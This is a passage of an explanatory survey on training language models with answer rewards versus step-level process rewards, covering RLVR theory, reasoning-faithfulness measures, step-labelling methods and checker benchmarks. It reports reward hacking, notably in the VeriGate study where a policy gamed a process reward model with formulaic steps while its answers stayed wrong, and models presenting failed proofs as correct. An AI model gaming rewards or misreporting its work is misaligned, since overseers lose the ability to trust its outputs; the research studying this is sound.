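These figures cover questions where the model's most common choice was correct. When only a few of the 32 chains picked the right option, flawed reasoning was even more likely.

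Models have become much better at writing proofs since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO problems, with a jury of three models marking the proofs and people reviewing every solution. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the whole 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in tests that gave no credit for a proof with an essential gap. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an open system that works entirely in English and reached the gold-medal threshold at the same olympiad, with 30 points out of 42.

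Models have become less likely to present failed solutions as correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. In August 2026, MathArena asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements, and it did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It also labelled all 13 of its wrong answers to final-answer questions as guesses.

So some models that give good answers can now write good proofs too. But the newer scores don't show that they learned this from answer keys. Moshkov and colleagues, for example, trained two specialist versions of their model for this work and had the system check and revise its own drafts.

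### Can answer rewards improve the reasoning anyway?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they can, even if nobody reads a single step. Let p be the share of rollouts whose chain is sound, meaning accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. For a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are

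sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
unsound chain: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the update favours sound chains on average and p should rise. The difference α − β is the same quantity as J above, with the answer key in the role of an imperfect checker of reasoning.

Suppose a model's reasoning is sound with probability p = 0.1, and it reaches the right answer with probability α = 0.9 when the reasoning is sound and β = 0.2 when it is not. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.27 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.44. After subtracting the mean and dividing by σ, the average normalized reward is +1.42 for a sound chain and −0.16 for an unsound one. At this stage, only a third of the right answers have sound reasoning behind them. If training raises p to 0.5 while α and β stay the same, that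 share rises to 82%.

The theorem concerns averages, and each lucky chain in this example still gets an advantage of +1.64, the same as a sound chain with the right answer. The same algebra applies to any recognisable style of reasoning. If a style succeeds with probability s, and rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average advantage is (s − μ)/σ. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut that works 60% of the time while the mean reward is 0.27, however bad its logic, and starts to discourage it only once the mean passes 0.6. Training may never discourage a shortcut that works as often as careful reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

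GRPO also gives the most weight to the right answers that are most likely to be luck. If k of G rollouts are right, each right one has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). With 32 rollouts, this is 1 when half are right and 5.57 when only one is. On a question with five options, blind guessing would average about six right answers out of 32. Schumann and Riezler use the number of right answers to estimate the probability that a model does better than guessing, and their formula gives 0.6% for one right answer in 32. Reducing the weight of such cases during training increased the number of sound reasoning chains and right answers.

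Wen and colleagues investigated a dispute about how much RLVR teaches a model. If a problem counts as solved when any of many attempts is right, the base model often catches up with the trained one. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes after many attempts were lucky, so they counted a problem as solved only if some attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. By this stricter count, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR stayed ahead of the original on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on a third that contained many physics problems.

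They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. By then, checking answers against the key provided little training signal on those questions, because every response in most groups had the correct answer.

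These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that read each chain several times. Wen and colleagues reported results for chains that passed at least one reading, a majority, or all of them, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model kept its lead even when chains had to pass every reading. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested what appears to be the same judge on proofs with human labels, and it was right only 70.7% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have been right 64% of the time. Taking the majority of five readings raised the judge's accuracy only to 71.3%, because repetition doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. AIME solutions may be easier to judge than olympiad proofs. Still, if the judge scored the tidier style of a trained model more highly, it would exaggerate the gain, so the result is better evidence that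 reasoning improved than of how much it improved.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of reasoning can be sound and still have nothing to do with how the model got its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measures whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models rely on the reasoning they write, and whether it makes that reasoning clear enough for someone else to follow.

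Their measure of reliance is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. They cut a chain off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. If the full chain has T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cutting point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already sure of 408 before writing "17 × 20", cutting the chain changes nothing and CIR is close to zero. If it becomes sure only at the final addition, CIR is high.

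The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning, or SR. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once from the chain alone. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. "340 + 68" passes because it can be solved without the question, but "Split the multiplication into easier parts and add them" fails because it could describe any multiplication.

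In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was in effect fixed before its reasoning began. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

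To test whether the reasoning chains improved accuracy, the researchers trained the model again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this version did as well as the one trained with reasoning, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the version trained with reasoning was 18 percentage points more accurate. Where both measures were low, the chain was mostly a by-product that training reinforced because it accompanied right answers.

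This seems to conflict with the finding of Wen and colleagues, but α − β may reconcile the two. On AIME problems, a model that reasons badly rarely gets the right answer, so rewarding correct answers also favors good reasoning. On a puzzle that the model can learn to solve without writing anything, a vague chain succeeds as often as a careful one, so α − β is close to zero and the reward doesn't depend on what the chain contains. Yu and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, and many of their tasks were short puzzles of this kind, so their counts aren't estimates for the largest models on hard problems. CIR may also miss some uses of a chain, such as when a model has a likely answer early and writes the steps to check it.

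Two remedies worked. The first was to train the model on a few reasoning traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before the usual RLVR. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, training with 64 traces per task raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, whereas both ended below 0.1 without the traces. Accuracy also rose. The second remedy, which needed no expert traces, added CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gains in SR held up in a stricter test that removed restatements of the question from the chain, which rules out the most obvious way to game SR, restating the question.

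Neither reward tests whether a step is true. CIR is computed entirely from the policy's own probabilities, and SR measures only whether GPT-4o-mini gives the same reply twice. A model that actually got 408 by adding 350 and 58 could score well on both.

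## How can a single step of reasoning be checked?

If a model calculates 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, 350 + 58 = 408, its final answer matches the answer key even though the first two steps are wrong. Checking each step can catch errors like these, and it could also work on proofs, which have no short answer to match. Steps are harder to check in longer arguments, because people disagree about where a step begins and ends and about what makes one wrong.

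### What makes a step wrong?

Many researchers split a solution into steps at its blank lines. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others had several deductions in one paragraph. They had a language model redivide each solution before people labelled it, and removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process. The division affects the labels. For example, "17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 350 + 68 = 418" is wrong as a single step, but when split up it contains a false product, a true product and a correct addition that uses the false product.

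That addition could be labelled right or wrong, because 350 and 68 do sum to 418, but 418 is not the product of 17 and 24. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they label only the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses strict marking, as in a mathematics contest, and counts every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. Two checkers can therefore agree completely about the mathematics and still label most of a solution differently.

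A model may also write "17 × 20 = 350. No, 340" and carry on correctly. The first statement is false but harmless, and a reward that penalized it could discourage the model from correcting itself. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step as good if it corrects an earlier mistake. It also labels a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, so a true statement can be labelled bad because it is hard to check.

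Some steps are true but useless, such as "17 × 24 = 24 × 17". Judging usefulness is more subjective than judging truth. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step scorer for models that look up documents, and compares its automatic labels with a frontier model's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful new information.

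### Small error rates add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent. A flawless chain of n steps then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of flawless 100-step chains, the checker could flag no more than about one valid step in 2,000. A real checker's mistakes probably cluster, for instance in chains with unusual notation. In that case, more than 37% of flawless 100-step chains would pass at the same 1% error rate.

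Finding the first error is even harder, because the checker must also pass every valid step before it. If the checker passes a valid step 99% of the time and recognises an error 90% of the time, its chance of correctly finding a first error at step 50 is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.9, or about 55%.

Length causes a similar problem when the checker gives scores instead of flags. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A flawless 100-step chain with 0.99 on every step scores 0.37. A five-step chain with four steps at 0.99 and a doubtful one at 0.5 scores 0.48, so it ranks higher. Using the lowest step score instead removes the penalty for length but ignores every doubt except the largest.

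Researchers mostly test step checkers on short solutions. Those in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, so good results there don't show that a checker would work on a chain of several hundred steps.

### Asking people

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K, the best-known collection of human labels for reasoning steps. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 solved contest problems, writing one step per line, and people labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and any other step is negative.

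At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. The researchers therefore switched to complete solutions and had labellers stop at the first negative step, which avoided the question of how to label steps that depend on an error.

The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which meant that the PRM was mistaken about at least one step. They collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

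The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain after removing quality checks and steps that labellers couldn't complete. Even at one minute per label, a million labels would take more than 16,000 hours. Harder mathematics takes much longer. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review.

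To join the PRM800K project, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The researchers kept testing the labellers after that and removed those whose work slipped, so the entry requirement doesn't show that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong, as Pisano and Navigli (2026) infer in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. The labellers also saw the correct final answer to each problem, which sometimes let them resolve their own misunderstandings. PRM800K therefore relies on both human judgment and an answer key, and labellers would have no answer key for an open problem.

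ProcessBench had similar difficulties with annotators who had doctoral-level training in mathematics. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. ProcessBench kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on the location of the first error, and about 30% were discarded. Among the solutions kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest set of problems, and on 95.9% of the sound ones for school word problems.

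### Working backwards from the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with more sampling. They cut a solution off after step i and had a model, which they call the completer, finish it N times. If a* is the known answer and aⱼ is the answer that continuation j reaches, the step's two possible labels are

soft label = (number of j with aⱼ = a*) / N
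hard label = 1 if aⱼ = a* for any j, and 0 otherwise.

For example, eight continuations might follow the prefix "17 × 20 = 350". Seven add 68 to 350 and get 418. One corrects 350 to 340 and gets 408, the right answer. The soft label is 1/8, or 0.125, which is suitably low. The hard label is 1 because one continuation is right, so this lenient rule records a false step as correct.

Taking more samples makes the lenient rule worse at catching such slips. If each continuation has a 1/8 chance of repairing the error, the chance that at least one does is 41% for four continuations, 66% for eight and 99% for 32. Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with 160 steps they had labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, perhaps for this reason. The soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew.

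But even with unlimited samples, a soft label measures the completer's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compare it to a value model, which predicts future success, and argue that a PRM should judge the current step. A stronger completer might repair the slip in four continuations out of eight, raising the soft label to 0.5, although the step's claim that 17 × 20 = 350 would still be wrong. A continuation from 350 can also reach 408 without repairing the slip, if it miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58. Conversely, if a problem is too hard for the completer, all eight continuations may fail after a valid step.

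Lucky continuations are a bigger problem on hard questions. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer to school word problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the harder Omni-MATH problems. Those solutions came from open models available in 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Sampling costs less than human labour but still takes many continuations. At eight per step, a 100-step chain needs 800. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a method that reduces this number by binary search. It tests the middle of the chain, then the middle of whichever half should contain the first error. This takes about seven tests instead of 100, or about 56 continuations. The search assumes that continuations succeed when they start before the first error and fail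 when they start after it. If a continuation repairs the error, the search moves to the wrong half.

*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the soft label directly as a reward on questions about videos, without training a PRM. With its four continuations per step, the score of a step with a true success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 0.25. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy, depend on how the chain is divided into steps, and take a lot of computing power to produce.

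In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues score steps without sampling continuations. They show the policy a question with its answer, have it write several reasoning chains, and keep the chain that makes the answer most probable. A step in a new rollout gets a high score if the text so far makes some later part of this reference chain much more probable. The score therefore measures agreement with a chain that the policy wrote after seeing the answer. If the reference chain contains a mistake, a step can get a high score for making that mistake more probable.

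### Step rewards from a whole-solution label

Another group of methods derives step scores from whole solutions. Pisano and Navigli mention PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, as one that needs no explicit step labels. It uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other learns to predict whether a complete solution has the right answer, and its prediction depends on a sum over the solution's tokens:

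r = β Σ log(π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)).

Here π_φ(yₜ) and π_ref(yₜ) are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference assign to token yₜ after the preceding text, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Because r is a sum over tokens, the part from one step's tokens can serve as that step's reward. *SCAN* (2025) explains the rationale, which is that an optimised language model also works as a reward model.

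Suppose that after "17 × 20 =" the reference model gives 350 a probability of 0.04 and the trained copy gives it 0.02. With β = 1, that token contributes log 0.5, or −0.69. If the probability of 340 has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, choosing 340 contributes +0.05. Nobody labelled either product as right or wrong, but the trained copy learned to disfavour 350 because solutions containing it usually ended in a wrong answer.

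PRIME keeps training this copy on new rollouts from the policy, which takes little work because only the final answers need marking. But these labels constrain only the total reward for each solution, so they can't determine which step caused a wrong answer. If careless solutions often begin with a particular phrase, that phrase may receive a negative reward even though nothing is wrong with it. As with rollout estimates, the only outside information the method needs is the known answer.

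### Critiques, planners and proof checkers

A general language model can also read a solution and write a critique. One ProcessBench problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution being checked correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then includes the false claim that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tested the claim with θ = 30° and found that cos 150° is −√3/2 but cos 30° is √3/2. It correctly identified the paragraph containing the claim as the location of the first error.

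A judge model can critique a reasoning step without an answer key, using only what it learned in training as outside information. A critique that gives a counterexample is more useful than a bare score because a person or program can check the counterexample. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step before giving a verdict. The judge doesn't need an answer key when it is used, but the step labels for its training come from rollouts and known answers.

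Pisano and Navigli get labels from planning puzzles, whose rules settle what every action does. A program describes a puzzle in a formal language, and a search algorithm that always finds a shortest plan grades each possible action:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, such as lifting a block that has another on top | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Requires returning to an earlier state | 0.5 |
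| Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

Another program turns the actions into English steps. This produces 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems, without human labels or sampling from a language model. Adding these steps to the PRM800K and Math-Shepherd datasets improved the process reward models trained on that data, in mathematics and especially outside it.

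The grades are exact because the rules specify everything about these puzzles, which is rarely true of an argument in English. They also combine validity with usefulness, since a legal but disastrous move gets only 0.25. The procedure grades alternatives at every state but advances through each puzzle by optimal moves. A PRM's training data therefore contains no valid steps that rest on an earlier mistake, the case on which human labellers disagree.

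*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label reasoning steps written in English. A language model writes a proof that pairs each English step with a formal one, without access to Lean's results. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. If one fails, that step and all later ones count as wrong. A second model removes proofs that failed only because of how the first model wrote the formal code. This process produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs.

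Lean's verdicts are reliable, but the labels are less so, because a formal step can fail even when the English step is sound. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the types of failure that most often led to these disagreements, but Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest types they kept.

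### Which labels produce the best checkers?

Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each. They tested the resulting PRMs in two ways. In the first test, each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer of the chosen solution was graded. In the second, each PRM had to find the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything gets 0.

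| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answer, best of 8 | First error (F1) | First error, Omni-MATH only (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although its dataset was the smallest. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because that dataset, PRM800K, contains different solutions from the others, chosen to be informative. The two middle rows are a fairer test, since they use the same questions and solutions. In those rows, judging each step worked better than estimating its chance of success, especially on hard problems. On school word problems, the model trained on Qwen rollout labels scored 74.0,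 compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels.

The four score about the same on the first test, with the Qwen rollouts slightly ahead if anything. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test rewards a PRM for approving bad reasoning with a right answer. They looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning, as in the 350 + 58 example. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them on average, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Of two PRMs that used the implicit method behind PRIME, the better one found the error in 27.4%, and it scored 31.3 on ProcessBench as a whole.

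Surprisingly, the lenient rule worked best for rollout labels. Performance fell as Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed. This may be because a valid step on a hard problem can also lead to only one success in eight, the same score as the incorrect step "17 × 20 = 350", so a stricter rule would reject both.

Combining two sources of labels helped more than adjusting the threshold. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the rollouts and a model judge agreed on the location of the error. About 40% met this condition, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With more data, the same approach produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 and that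 Alibaba's PRM still scored highest overall, which also suggests that good step labels matter.

### How well do current models find the first error?

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the best open PRM from other developers scored 42.1. GPT-4o scored 61.9 when prompted to write a critique, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. The table also includes two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they trained to check steps, each with different labels.

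| Checker | ProcessBench, first error (F1) | PRMBench, first error (%) | LeanPRM-Bench, every label right (%) | Hard2Verify, whole solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PRM800K labels | 83.0 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 63.1 |
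| Qwen3-4B, LeanPRM labels | 74.9 | 47.4 | 74.7 | 72.8 |

The ProcessBench scores are no higher than o1-mini's from two years earlier, but the newer test had models label every step, while the older one only had them name the first error, so the scores don't show that models have stopped improving. A 4-billion-parameter model also comes suspiciously close to Claude Fable 5.1, within two points on ProcessBench and about one point on PRMBench, whose makers inserted errors into correct solutions. Some of the remaining gap to a perfect score probably reflects mistaken labels or disagreement about what counts as an error. All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs, which could be due to shared blind spots or faulty labels.

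Hard2Verify separates strong and weak checkers more clearly. It consists of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems, most of which call for open-ended answers. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker checkers failed mainly because they approved nearly every step. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 checkers tested in 2025. The average of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions was 89.7% for judging whole solutions but only 70.6% for finding the first error.

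More recent models may do better. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to locate 3,197 errors in answers to hard science and general-knowledge questions. A second OpenAI model checked a sample of 12 locations and confirmed 11, but it accepted only 6 of the 11 corrections GPT-6 Astra proposed for them. The sample is tiny, and models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

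Agents are harder to check because their runs are longer and an early mistake may not show until much later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error originates from the step where it becomes visible. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on much longer runs. On software engineering tasks, the models could often tell that a run had failed, with an F1 of about 70%, but two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5, identified the exact step where it went wrong only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time. In every type of task, the models' guesses about where the error occurred were furthest off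 on the longest runs.

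## Does rewarding steps work better than rewarding answers?

A developer can use step scores to choose among solutions from a trained model, or to train the model that writes them. Step scores have worked well for choosing solutions, but results in training are mixed because training reinforces any text that scores well, including text that is wrong.

### An early comparison on school problems

In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write many solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer, as in STaR. For process supervision, they trained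 it to imitate solutions that people had written. This is a looser sense of "process supervision" than feedback on the model's own steps, but people did supply every step.

Each model then wrote 96 solutions per test problem and submitted its most common answer. The error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. Their steps differed more. When people read solutions with right answers, they found at least one mistake in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in one step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

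The figures for mistaken steps are rough because the readers often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both readers had to see a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two scorers to help choose among the 96 solutions. The outcome scorer learned from final answers, and the step scorer from 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. In some runs, they also trained the model to imitate its own highest-scoring solutions or steps.

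| How the model learned | What chose the answer | Wrong final answer (%) | Wrong step behind a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
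| Own solutions that the outcome scorer preferred | Outcome scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then own steps that the step scorer preferred | Step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Human solutions, then own solutions that the outcome scorer preferred | Outcome scorer | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The outcome scorer removed bad reasoning surprisingly well, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step is probably easier for a scorer than working out the answer itself. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

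*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a similar effect in judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict. Suppose a judge can't tell in advance whether a solution is right, so the correct verdict carries one bit of information. If training on verdicts alone lowers the judge's error rate to 10%, its written reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. If the validity of the steps determines the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least that much information about the steps too. This minimum is lower when the validity of the steps is a weaker guide to the outcome, as when errors often cancel out.

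### Choosing among many solutions

The best-known result in favour of process supervision came a year later. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed model based on GPT-4 and submitted the one a scorer ranked highest. They used 500 problems from MATH, a set of contest problems much harder than GSM8K. A PRM trained on human step labels picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote, even though it was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

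The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%.

The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so part of the gap could have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled test with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: by the position of the first error, by the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution, and by whether the final answer was correct. Scorers trained on the error positions did best at every amount of data. Those trained on the PRM's overall assessments came second, ahead of those trained on the answer check, presumably because the PRM rejected some solutions that reached the right answer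 through wrong reasoning.

All these tests graded only the final answer of the chosen solution, so they don't show how often the chosen solutions were valid throughout.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Problem difficulty is part of the explanation. Suppose a model solves a ten-step problem one time in twenty. Marking its answer right or wrong provides 0.29 bits of information on average. If the first error is equally likely at each step, also marking its position raises this to about 3.4 bits, twelve times as much. For a three-step problem that the model solves 60% of the time, marking the position of the first error raises the information only from 0.97 bits to about 1.6. School problems are closer to the second case, so step labels could add less information there.

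PRM800K also has about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind dataset. In the controlled test, a scorer trained on a few step labels did about as well as one trained on many answer labels, and did better only when trained on more step labels. Lightman and colleagues think this difference in scale explains the apparent conflict between the studies.

They also say that process supervision matched outcome supervision with less data in the DeepMind study, while Uesato and colleagues say that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. Both can be right if the first claim is about the number of solutions and the second is about the labels people had to provide. The step scorer learned from 1,560 solutions, whereas 96 samples on each of 7,118 training problems would give the outcome scorer more than 680,000. But a program can mark all of those using the one known answer to each problem, while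 a person has to read every step of the 1,560. The step scorer also started from the outcome scorer's parameters, so it benefited from the answer labels too.

The most important difference is that Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to rank a fixed model's outputs, leaving reinforcement learning for later work, while DeepMind also used them for further training. In DeepMind's closest comparison to that ranking, the two scorers chose among the imitator's solutions, and the error rates were 14.1% with step labels and 14.8% with answer labels. In the further training, the outcome scorer did as well as the step scorer. So neither study showed that rewarding steps trains a more accurate model than rewarding answers.

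### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but thought the benefit in training did not justify the extra computation. It added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

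R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

A scorer that ranks solutions well can still be bad for training. When it ranks 100 solutions, a flaw matters only if one of them happens to trigger it. During training, the policy can learn to trigger the flaw more and more often, as it can with a faulty answer checker. Suppose the reward is the product of the step scores. A rollout that restates the question in four harmless steps, each scoring 0.99, gets a reward of 0.96. A real attempt with three steps that score 0.99 and one difficult step that scores 0.6 gets only 0.58. GRPO will then reinforce the restatement, although it makes no progress.

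Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this kind of exploitation in *VeriGate*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the product of a PRM's step scores as its only reward. It solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% for a model trained on answers with ordinary GRPO. On MATH, the figures were 14.2% and 39.8%. In a run on especially hard problems, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed near zero.

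The PRM used as the reward gave these solutions an average score of 0.51, while a second PRM not used in training gave them 0.03. One problem was to find the area of a small circle as a fraction of the area of a large square, with another circle and square nested between them. The policy wrote numbered steps with headings such as "Identify the given shapes and their relationships" and earned a high score, but got the answer wrong (the correct ratio is π/8).

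With the same reward, a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 92.0% on GSM8K and 61.0% on MATH, each less than a point below ordinary GRPO. So "inevitably" is too strong for a training run of that size, though a longer run might have exposed more flaws to exploit.

### When are answers enough in theory?

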